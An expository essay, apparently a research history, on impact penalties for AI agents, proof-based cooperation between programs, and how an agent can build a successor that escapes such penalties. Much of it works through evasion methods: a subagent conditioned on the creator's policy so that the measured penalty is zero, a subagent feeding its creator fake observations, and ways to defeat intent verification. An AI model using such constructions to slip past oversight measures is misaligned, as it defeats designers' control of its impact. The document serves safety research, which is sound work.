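PrudentBot's second condition is a counterfactual test, since it concerns what the other program would do in a hypothetical match against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs some test of this kind if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot but not cooperate with CooperateBot. When the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, so an agent that considers only how its opponent acts towards it can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. The designers of impact penalties turned to hypotheticals for a similar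 reason, because some agents can't be distinguished by what they actually did.

Tests of this kind can fail. JustBot, another program in the same paper, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it does what FairBot does. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text defects against JustBot while JustBot cooperates, and so scores 3. JustBot checks how its opponent treats a stand-in, FairBot, and the opponent can tell FairBot from JustBot. The designers in the red-button story have the same problem when they simulate a robot that heads for the red button.

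There is also no best program overall. TrollBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, whereas PrudentBot defects against them. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For a creator choosing σ, this means that a successor can respond to any such difference between two policies.

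### Proofs that fit in a computer

No computer can run FairBot as described, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limited the search to proofs of at most k characters. The notation □ₖp means "p has a proof of at most k characters". FairBotₖ, which is the same program as DupocBot with limit k, cooperates if it finds such a proof that the other agent cooperates.

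The limit on proof length matters even in easy cases. Critch, Dennis and Russell consider CupodBot with a limit of ten characters against DefectBot. DefectBot's code plainly makes it defect, but the proof takes more than ten characters to write, so CupodBot finds no proof and cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

For two copies of FairBotₖ, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem is no longer enough, because the proof it promises might be too long. Critch's bounded version concerns a statement p(k) about programs with limit k. Suppose that the proof system proves, for every k,

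□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) is a proof length that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Then there is some threshold above which p(k) holds for every k, and the system proves this too.

The logarithm appears because a proof about programs with limit k has to include the number k. Writing k takes about log₂ k binary digits, so a limit of a trillion characters takes only 40 digits to write. The rest of the Löb argument is the same for every k. The limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof, and the proof fits once k is large enough. Below that threshold the programs may defect, and the theorem doesn't give the threshold's value.

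Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. The result holds if both limits are large and each program cooperates whenever a sufficiently short proof of the other's cooperation exists.

The search is still too slow to be practical if a program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the order. If both programs try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. Two strangers would have to agree on which proof to try, but a creator can give its successor the proof, so the successor only has to check it.

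### Running the other program after all

Proofs have another drawback. If the other program is a large neural network, Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Running it is much easier, provided something stops the endless chain of simulations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to do this with a little randomness. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, does the following:

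*With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action.*

When two such programs meet, the first probably simulates the second, which probably simulates the first, and so on. But each simulated program has an independent chance ε of cooperating without running another simulation. The probability that the chain reaches a depth of n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1, the average is nine simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. Both players therefore cooperate and get 2.

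Suppose one player submits DefectBot instead. The ε-grounded program cooperates with probability ε, which gives the defector 3, and otherwise copies the defection, which gives the defector 1. The defector's average is

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

This is no more than 2 as long as ε ≤ ½. With ε = 0.1, for example, defecting earns only 1.2.

A deviating player might instead cooperate some of the time. If its program cooperates with probability q, the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Each act of cooperation is worth 2 to the other side, and each defection is worth 1 to the defector, so the deviating player averages

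2(ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

For ε below ½, this rises with q, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. At exactly ½, every q earns 2. Above ½, the ε-grounded program cooperates unconditionally so often that defecting is the best reply. The limit depends on the payoffs. It is ⅔ in the game used in Oesterheld's later work, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and a lone defector earns 4.

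Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In the program's case, the "last round" is a simulation, and the whole repeated game takes place inside a single decision. Like FairBot, and unlike PrudentBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

### Which programs get along

By 2022, several programs could cooperate with their own copies without comparing text, but it wasn't obvious that they would cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proved that DupocBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC do. Critch, Dennis and Russell had introduced CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates".

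A short proof shows that DupocBot and the ε-grounded program cooperate with each other. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, whether or not it copies DupocBot. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, then it cooperates. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, and both programs therefore cooperate.

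The ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the original PrudentBot's test, which requires certain defection against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only that the other program defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1, θ can be as high as 0.9.

Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. When ε is below ½, that is more than one, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this in 2024 by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. A program uses the sequence to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already happened, then simulates all the players in those earlier rounds by passing them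 later parts of the sequence. This fixes the depth of simulation in advance, so the process ends.

With this shared randomness, simulation-based programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach together, provided that every player gets strictly more than their punishment level. Cooper and colleagues show that this can fail without shared randomness, using an example in which three pirates share 30 pieces of gold. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing, but if at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate defects with probability ¾ and arranges for all the simulations in a given program's run to show the same choice. Each of the other two then independently detects the defection only ¾ of the time. Often they don't both hire lawyers, so the deviating pirate averages more than 10 whatever punishment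 they use. A creator can avoid this problem by giving itself and its successor the same random numbers.

### The mirror-image match

Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. They expected DupocBot to defect and CupodBot to cooperate. If proof length is unlimited, the level-by-level method gives this answer immediately. At level 0, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From level 1 on, neither finds the proof it is looking for, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates by default. The hard part was proving the same result for programs that limit proof length.

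A symmetry argument suggests, but doesn't prove, that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, so the two should do opposite things, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. But the swap doesn't change the proof system that both programs use, and in principle a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection.

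In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by designing a proof system in which the swap works. It represents the two actions by constants and has an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the constants in any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions. Whatever the limit, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

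They also wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months, and AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. One result corrects an earlier claim about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". With a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against everyone, whereas Critch, Dennis and Russell had said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof of the sentence would make DIMCID defect, and the defection would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable. The agent choosing between five and ten dollars has the same difficulty with hypotheticals about its own action. CIMCIC avoids the problem because it acts on its proof by cooperating, which makes the "if" part true.

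PrudentBot's behaviour is still partly unknown when proof length is limited. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must find a proof of at most k symbols that DupocBot, searching all proofs of up to k symbols, finds nothing when it plays DefectBot. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that the two programs cooperate if it does and defect if it doesn't, and that the same is true of two PrudentBots. The table above is certain only for proofs of unlimited length. Their paper also studies programs that learn only part of the other's code.

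### Is my creator pursuing R?

A successor that reads its creator's policy needs to recognize whether the creator is pursuing R, the reward the designers use for measurement. Some readers thought this made Armstrong's construction circular, because the quickest way to the red button depends on what the successor does. Löb's theorem gives the successor a test with a definite answer.

The helper is programmed to stand aside if it finds a proof that the robot's policy is the quickest way to the red button, given how the helper behaves. Otherwise, it gets the blue button pressed. In this example, the robot's policy is to walk straight to the red button, and P is the statement "this policy is the quickest".

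1. If P has a proof, the helper stands aside, because of its program.
2. If the helper stands aside, nothing blocks the robot, so walking straight there is the quickest way, and P is true.
3. Together these give □P → P, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof.

If the search limit is large enough, or if the robot supplies the proof, the helper finds the proof and stands aside. The designers see this in their simulation. On the real floor, the robot sits still. A robot that never moves can't reach the button, so the statement "sitting still is the quickest way" is false and has no proof. The helper therefore goes to work on the blue button.

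The direction of the test matters, as it does for DupocBot and CupodBot. Suppose the helper instead blocked the direct route if it could prove that the robot's policy was not the quickest, and stood aside otherwise. Then a proof that walking straight to the red button is not the quickest way would make the helper block the route, and so make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The helper would therefore obstruct the simulated robot, and the designers would see a change in the robot's ability to reach the button, which is what the robot wanted to avoid.

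If the creator is a neural network, the successor may be unable to prove anything about it, but it can still run a copy. With probability ε, the successor would stand aside without running the copy. Otherwise, it would simulate the creator's policy and respond to what the creator does. Two players with opposed interests need ε to be small enough to deter defection. Here nobody needs deterring, so ε only has to be above zero for the simulations to stop. The creator will still want ε to be small, because it loses the successor's work whenever the successor stands aside without checking. With ε = 0.01, a creator whose policy also simulates the successor would cause about 99 simulations of itself on average, while a creator that does nothing would cause at most one.

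## 2012–2018: penalties measured against inaction, and the first warnings about subagents

Researchers proposed impact penalties as a way to make a powerful AI system safe without first telling it what people value. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) starts from ordinary goals such as making paperclips, filtering spam from one email account or curing one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these goals roughly as its designers meant, but a very powerful one could cover the Earth with paperclip factories, shut down the internet or kill the patient to eliminate the cancer.

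Designers could add exceptions to the goal, such as "and don't kill anyone", but the list would have to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a single general term that would make the system leave most of the world alone. Their system maximizes

u − μ × (penalty for impact),

where u measures success at the task and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put a ceiling on u that is easy to get close to, but no ceiling on the penalty, so that success at the task can't pay for an enormous impact. Such a system should make a few more paperclips and leave it there.

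### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong had sketched the idea in 2012, in a post called *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. The post proposed one of the earliest impact penalties, for a "master" AI whose only action is to write the source code of its successor, a "disciple" AI that does the work. The code travels along a wire, and a random event occasionally erases it on the way. The penalty depends on how much the future differs between the case where the code arrives and the case where it is lost.

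In the 2017 version, the wire carries the signal that switches the AI on. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, which is almost certain, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. Comparing the two cases in full detail is no use, because any world that contains the running AI has probability zero given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group worlds by their answers to a huge list of questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of answers in world w, the penalty is

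max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

For example, if one list of answers has probability 0.30 with the AI off and 0.34 with it on, and no other list's probability changes by more, the penalty is 0.04.

These probabilities are the AI's own forecasts, so the penalty does not count pure accidents. Suppose the AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who votes differently because of them and swings a close election. The AI could not have predicted this, so its forecasts for the two cases hardly differ and the penalty stays small.

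The designers don't have to say which answers are good, but they do have to choose μ, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this could be dangerous. The AI might do nothing while designers lower μ a million times, then behave dangerously after the next reduction. An AI that controlled the whole world could also set every answer to its usual value. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that billions of constraints would stop the AI before it gained that control, but a commenter on the 2012 post expected the penalty to make the AI deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its accidental effects and return the world to where it would have been.

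This penalty compares states of the world, so a disciple's effect on the Shanghai stock exchange counts towards it whether or not the master could have caused that effect itself. Later designs measured what the agent is able to do, so designers don't need the list of questions, but the penalty then depends on the agent's hypothetical behaviour.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* that designers of such penalties can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The penalty compares the current state with the baseline state, and the deviation measure turns the difference between them into a number.

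They illustrate the choice of baseline with a conveyor belt that advances one cell after each of the agent's actions. In one version, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it, and the agent should not interfere. In the other, it carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns the agent a reward. Suppose for now that the deviation measure is a plain distance between states.

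A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent when the world differs from how it was when the agent began. The sushi was there at the start, so the agent is penalized once the person has eaten it. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, a fault called interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase would also have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to be smashed, which is called offsetting.

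In 2018, Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, used a different baseline, which was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Krakovna, in a comment on Turner's post, called this a stepwise inaction baseline. Once the vase is safely on the floor, it stays there if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline can miss delayed effects, though. Suppose the agent puts a safe vase on the belt. One turn later the vase is still whole, so the penalty covers only the change in its position. On every later turn, the vase moves towards the edge even if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for the crash.

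Rollouts are meant to fix this. The designers project both branches some turns ahead, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compare the results. In Turner's example, an agent plans to open a door, cross a room and sit down. To calculate the penalty for opening the door, Turner compares three turns of doing nothing with opening the door and then doing nothing for two turns. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, a long enough rollout includes the crash, so the agent is penalized immediately.

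| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a person | Vase the agent should rescue | Safe vase the agent puts on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi away | Agent rescues it | Penalty for the crash |
| Inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it, then puts it back | Penalty for the crash |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it | No penalty for the crash |
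| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Agent leaves it alone | Agent rescues it if the reward exceeds a one-off penalty | Penalty for the crash |

All the inaction baselines also work well only when doing nothing is a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would crash if the agent didn't steer. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. They would prefer to compare with a policy that keeps the car smoothly on the road, but designers would have to write such a policy separately for each task.

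### Relative reachability

A better deviation measure can also prevent offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues write C(S; s) for the "coverage" of state s from state S, a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent could get from S to s. If S_t is the current state and S′_t the baseline, the penalty is

d(S_t; S′_t) = Σ over s of max(C(S′_t; s) − C(S_t; s), 0).

The sum includes everything that is harder to reach than it would be from the baseline and leaves out anything that is easier.

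In the simplest version, coverage is 1 if the agent can reach s and 0 if it can't. A room with two vases, for example, has four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach "both whole" or "only the second broken", so the penalty is 2. If it then breaks the second, it can no longer reach "only the first broken" either, and the penalty rises to 3. A cruder rule that penalized the agent only for being unable to restore the room would give the same penalty for one broken vase as for two, so after breaking the first vase the agent would have no reason to avoid breaking the second.

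This measure works with the inaction baseline on the conveyor belt. The vase is broken in the baseline state. An agent that has rescued the vase can still break it later, so it hasn't lost access to any state and the penalty is zero.

A second version of coverage takes time into account:

C(S; s) = the highest value, over all policies π, of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps π takes to get from S to s. This is V_R(S) for a reward of 1 on reaching s. Relative reachability is therefore built out of what the agent could do if it dropped its task and headed for s, for every s in turn. With a low γ and long episodes, Krakovna and colleagues expect that offsetting could return, because breaking the rescued vase would take time and the small penalties for this would accumulate.

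### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's design extends the same idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Armstrong and Levinstein had already suggested checking whether the AI changes the expected value of many different utility functions. Turner measures how much of each one the agent could get if it tried, and compares the difference to that between the dollars someone has and the additional dollars they could earn within a year. The penalty for action a in state s is

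Σ over R of |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)|,

where the sum runs over a set of auxiliary rewards R. The baseline is the stepwise one, and the absolute value means that gains in ability count as much as losses.

Suppose the robot is eight squares from the red button, γ = 0.9, and the only auxiliary reward is for reaching the button. The penalty is 0.9⁸ − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.043 for a step towards the button, 0.9⁹ − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.039 for a step away, and zero for waiting.

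Turner penalized gains because an agent that becomes better at almost everything is acquiring power. In one worked example, an agent is on a row of three squares, with an auxiliary goal for standing on each square. The agent assigns a 95% probability to a human being about to switch it off. Once switched off, it can achieve none of the goals, but if it disables the switch first, it can achieve any one of them. Disabling the switch therefore changes its attainable utility by 0.95, averaged over the three goals.

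Turner scales this number by dividing it by the product of the penalty for some trivial act, such as making one paperclip, and a budget of how many such acts the agent may perform. If the penalty for the paperclip is 0.5 and the budget is one, the scaled penalty is 1.9. The agent's own utility can't exceed 1, so it leaves the switch alone.

The original proposal sums over every computable utility function, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, which no real system could calculate. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) presented the method as a research paper. Its abstract, reprinted in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards produced conservative but effective behaviour. Random rewards contain no information about what people want, so this result bears on whether designers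 can avoid listing human values. Researchers still use the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the sum of absolute differences from a baseline action and adds a way to adjust the penalty's strength while the agent runs.

Krakovna had doubts about penalizing all gains, because such a penalty treats an off switch the same whether it is a supervisor's tool, which the agent should respect, or just an obstacle. She also came to doubt that an impact measure could be useful without relying on human values at all. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said this was probably impossible and credited the point to Rohin Shah.

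### What the gridworlds tested

Krakovna and colleagues tried five penalties in three small grid environments. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. The experimenters also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, that takes this reward and subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner. The longer route has a safety score of 43, and the shortest route has 35. The other environments were the two conveyor belts, with 20 steps per episode.

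| Deviation measure | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Distance between states | Inaction | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Distance between states | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Difficulty of returning to the start | Starting state | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

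Only relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed in every environment. In the vase environment, the agent with the distance penalty and the inaction baseline took the vase off the belt and then put it back, as expected from the argument about offsetting. These tests were easy conditions for the penalties because the experimenters calculated each penalty with full knowledge of the environment.

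Turner used seven gridworlds, featuring a box, a vase, a moving dog, a burning building, both conveyor belts and an off switch. A version of the agent that planned ahead using the simulator held back until near the end of its plan, to avoid a penalty for waiting after it had entered the dog's path. A version that learned action values by trial and error had trouble with the dog and the off switch, because it could compare the results of waiting only one step ahead. Turner expected relative reachability to pass the first six tests and fail the off-switch test. Turner also reported a point from a friend or critic that success in such simple worlds is a little like proving a system intelligent by having it play tic-tac-toe.

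Neither project describes an environment in which the agent could build another agent. Some environments contained moving people, dogs or belts, but the agent hadn't made them and couldn't program how they would respond to it. The results therefore support the reasoning about vases and sushi, but they aren't evidence about successors.

### Warnings from 2015

By then Armstrong had been worrying about successors for several years. In April 2015, in *high impact from low impact*, he looked for a way to get useful work from AIs that avoid having an impact. In his example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could destroy it if aimed correctly. One AI supplies the x-coordinate and another the y-coordinate, each assuming that the other's message will be scrambled. Each therefore expects the laser to miss whatever answer it gives, and concludes that a correct answer would have little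 impact. Both give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid.

Armstrong added that "subagent problems" could defeat this scheme. One AI, told to assume that the other's message is scrambled, might create an agent that behaves nicely if the message is scrambled but "completely crazily" if it isn't. The message is not in fact scrambled, but the scheme evaluates the AI only on the assumed case, so the crazy behaviour does not count against it. This agent already has the structure of σ, except that it responds to a fact about the world rather than to its creator's policy.

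Armstrong and Levinstein met the same difficulty when they considered letting an AI learn a concept of low impact in the assumed case and write it into a subagent for use in the real one. The AI might learn "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts", which fits the assumed case perfectly. People can see that this concept is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein knew of no easy way to rule out such concepts formally. They compared the problem to philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour word that fits all the evidence so far as well as "green" does but leads to different predictions about the future.

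Banning subagents would require defining them, which Armstrong noted in 2015 is itself hard. A robot with its own motor may be an easy case, but an edited configuration file or a persuaded human could do the same job. If the definition is incomplete, an agent can evade the ban by creating a kind of helper that the definition leaves out.

### The exchange of 2018

Turner's post listed properties that an impact measure should have. One was that it should penalize creating a high-impact successor as much as becoming one. Turner thought the new penalty had this property because it doesn't depend on who is to blame for an effect, so creating such a successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent".

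Armstrong disagreed in the comments. He imagined an action that unleashes a subagent, which kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave as the humans would have. Turner asked how an agent could become very powerful without its attainable utility increasing. Armstrong answered that the creator would design the subagent to prevent that increase. The subagent would pursue the creator's goal while minimizing the penalty, and would deliberately be outside the creator's control.

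Turner replied that the penalty would apply whether or not the creator could hijack the powerful new agent, because the creator's attainable utility would change either way. If the creator could hijack the agent, it would become better at achieving other goals. If it couldn't, the agent would get in its way and make it worse at achieving them.

The reply is sound for a successor whose behaviour doesn't depend on the creator's policy. Write v_R(π, ρ) for the expected discounted reward R when the creator follows π and the successor follows ρ. If ρ is fixed, then once the successor exists, the most the creator can get of R is

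max over π of v_R(π, ρ).

To avoid the penalty, one and the same ρ would have to leave this number unchanged for every R in the auxiliary set. A successor that is busy taking over the world will use up things that many goals require, or make them easier to get, so it can hardly be neutral towards all of them. (With only a few auxiliary rewards it might manage this by luck, for instance by working far away from anything they concern.)

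If the successor follows σ(π), the quantity becomes

max over π of v_R(π, σ(π)),

and the argument no longer goes through. The creator can program a different response to each policy, so the successor can help a creator that pursues one goal and hinder a creator that pursues another, by whatever amount keeps each number where it was. Turner's dilemma treats a successor that the creator can't control as an obstacle. But a successor can be beyond its creator's control and still get out of the way when the creator starts walking towards the red button.

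Another commenter under the post came close to saying this. Suppose an agent can easily achieve goal A, can't affect goal B, and really wants a third goal that is too complicated to carry much weight in the penalty. It could build a powerful helper that works on the third goal but switches to A "if AUP asked nicely" (AUP is the agent with Turner's penalty). The agent can then still achieve A and still can't affect B, so its measured abilities barely change, even though the helper is free to do whatever else it wants.

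Turner had in fact listed an adaptive device among the known ways to cheat the penalty, under the name "observational wireheading". The device detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it observations that keep its attainable utility unchanged. Armstrong worked out a version of this as a proof. Turner's auxiliary goals were defined over the record of the agent's actions and observations, and the proof exploits that:

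1. On the first turn, the agent can take a dummy action that has no effect, or an action that creates a subagent.
2. The subagent shows its creator exactly what the creator would have observed if it had done nothing, and otherwise maximizes the creator's goal.
3. The creator's records in the two cases then differ only in the name of the first action.
4. Swapping the two names turns every auxiliary goal into another of about the same complexity, and so of about the same weight.
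5. The total penalty is therefore about the same for creating the subagent as for the dummy action.

Designers could avoid this problem by choosing auxiliary goals about the world itself, but Armstrong thought this would mean returning to the "twenty billion questions" approach.

Turner's defence was a second test, called intent verification, which compares each action with doing nothing. If the action doesn't improve the agent's prospects for its own goal, the test adds a penalty of 1.01. Since the agent's utility can't exceed 1, it would never take such an action, and Turner argued that it couldn't build a deceptive device without taking some. Armstrong objected that modest plans also require such actions. Turner answered that making one paperclip is still better than doing nothing, but agreed that how far this defence would hold was an open question. Armstrong then imagined a paperclip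 machine that makes one paperclip and asks whether the agent is sure it wants no more. An agent that answers yes has passed up paperclips, so in his view the test can't distinguish restraint from trickery.

The post also didn't settle what happens to an agent's projects after somebody switches the agent off. The projects may continue, a problem that people designing shutdown rules also faced. Armstrong hadn't yet said how the subagent that keeps the penalty small should respond to each of its creator's possible actions. In February 2020 he wrote down a rule for this, under which the creator incurs no penalty for building the subagent.

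## February 2020: a construction in which building the successor costs nothing

In a post called *Appendix*, Armstrong described his first example, in which a penalty on attainable utility works until the agent builds a helper. A robot stands in a very long corridor and gets a reward of 1 for standing on a blue button at the far end. Each turn it can move one square in any direction, handle anything in the eight squares around it, or do nothing. The top wall has an alcove every three squares, each with a glowing square inside. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which makes it very powerful in this small world.

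The designers don't want the robot to gain this power, so they add a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. Their auxiliary reward R gives a large reward, Ω, if the robot is ever on the red button. A robot that is k moves from the nearest teleporter needs k + 1 turns to reach the red button, so the value of R is Ωγᵏ⁺¹. At the start, k is 2. With Ω = 100 and γ = 0.9, Turner's penalty is about 7.3 for a step towards a teleporter and about 6.6 for a step away. Both outweigh a reward of 1, so the penalty works as intended. The robot zigzags down the corridor to the blue button, staying exactly two moves from a teleporter.

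Now suppose the parts for a second robot lie next to the first. The first robot assembles them without moving, so it is still two moves from a teleporter, which is still its quickest route to the red button. Its attainable R never changes, so it incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing for ever, so the penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing and is zero every turn. The second robot walks to a teleporter, jumps to the blue button and earns the reward for its creator. This takes three turns, so the plan beats walking if the walk would take over three turns longer than the building.

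Armstrong added two variations. If the penalty counts only gains in ability, the second robot can take its creator apart. If it also counts losses, the second robot can first promise to teleport to the red button within two turns of being asked. Asking takes one turn, so the creator could still get the red button pressed in three turns, as it could at the start, but it never asks.

Turner, whose penalty the example targeted, welcomed it and called the underlying problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He also pointed out that the creator has more actions than it appears to have on the grid, because it can send the successor requests and program it to react to everything that has happened so far.

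The successor in the corridor hardly uses this freedom. The penalty contains only one reward, and the successor doesn't interfere with the red button or the creator's route to it. With many auxiliary rewards, the successor could not leave its creator's prospects so unaffected, as Turner had argued in 2018. Armstrong's general argument therefore allows the successor to interfere with those prospects, as long as it stops in the cases the designers check.

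### Four assumptions and a rule

He published the argument on 13 February 2020 in *In theory*. To separate the cost of having a successor from the cost of assembling one, he let the creator build it in a single action. Call that action "build". Turner's penalty then adds up the differences between Q_R(s, build) and Q_R(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary rewards, and Armstrong showed that it is zero under four assumptions:

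1. The creator can make its policy visible to the successor.
2. The successor can disassemble itself.
3. The successor has a policy, here called π_free, that yields no more of any R than Q_R(s, ∅), which is what the creator would get by doing nothing for one turn and then pursuing R.
4. The creator fixes in advance how the successor will choose its next move.

The successor's rule for that move is:

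*If the creator has switched to the policy that maximizes R, disassemble. Otherwise, follow π_free.*

Q_R(s, build) is the value of building the successor and then doing whatever is best for R. There are two cases.

- The creator builds the successor and then switches to maximizing R. The successor takes itself apart. The creator has used up one turn and is in a world without a successor, exactly as if it had spent the turn doing nothing. It gets Q_R(s, ∅).
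- The creator builds the successor and then does anything else. The successor follows π_free, and R comes to at most Q_R(s, ∅).

The better of the two is Q_R(s, ∅), so

Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, ∅).

The same reasoning applies to every R in the sum, and the penalty vanishes.

The third assumption is needed because of the second case. Q_R is the value of the creator's best option, which could be to leave the successor alone and let π_free produce the reward. If that produced more of R than the creator could get without a successor, Q_R(s, build) would rise and the creator would incur a penalty for building.

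This argument avoids Turner's objection from two years earlier, because the successor has to get only one R right, the one its creator is pursuing. Armstrong noted that the successor doesn't even need to disassemble. Its possible responses range from maximally helpful to maximally obstructive, and it would be surprising if none of them left the creator exactly as well off as it would be with no successor.

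A reader of *Appendix* asked whether the trick works because the agent treats itself specially. To calculate the penalty, the agent imagines changing its own goals, but it knows how the successor will behave and can program it to respond to each imagined change. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the reason.

### A button five moves away

Suppose a button is five moves from the creator, R pays 1 the first time any robot reaches it, and γ = 0.9. The parts for a successor are passing on a conveyor belt, so the creator must build now or never. If it does nothing this turn and then walks, it arrives on turn six, and Q_R(s, ∅) = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. Here is what five different successors would cost:

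| Successor | Best value of R after building | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Never does anything | 0.531 | 0 |
| Always goes to the button, arriving on turn three | 0.729 | 0.198 |
| Always seals the button off | 0 | 0.531 |
| Disassembles if the creator heads for the button, otherwise seals it off | 0.531 | 0 |
| Disassembles if the creator heads for the button, otherwise arrives there on turn three | 0.729 | 0.198 |

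For comparison, one step towards the button costs the creator 0.9⁵ − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.059.

The creator will in fact sit still after building the successor, so a successor that always seals off the button and one that does so only if the creator sits still will behave identically. Building the first incurs a penalty of 0.531 while building the second incurs none, because only the first would have sealed off the button if the creator had started walking.

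Building a successor that never acts also incurs no penalty, and that successor doesn't need to read its creator's policy. The same is true of any successor whose work doesn't affect R, like the one in the corridor. Conditional behaviour matters only when the successor would otherwise change the value of R.

The successor in the last row follows the rule but violates the third assumption. The quickest way to get the button pressed is now to wait for the successor, so the creator incurs the same penalty as it would for an unconditional helper. It would incur no penalty if the successor took until turn six or later. In a comment on a later post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a reader summed up the loophole by saying that an agent can achieve a goal without the penalty for it if it builds a subagent slightly worse at the goal than itself and lets it loose.

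Armstrong's fourth assumption binds the successor only on the next turn, but this gives it less freedom than it might seem, because Q_R also counts rewards on all later turns. If the successor is going to obey the rule on turn two and rush to the button on turn three, Q_R(s, build) already includes the effect of that rush. The limit on R therefore has to cover everything the successor would go on to do if the creator did not interfere.

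### If the parts stay within reach

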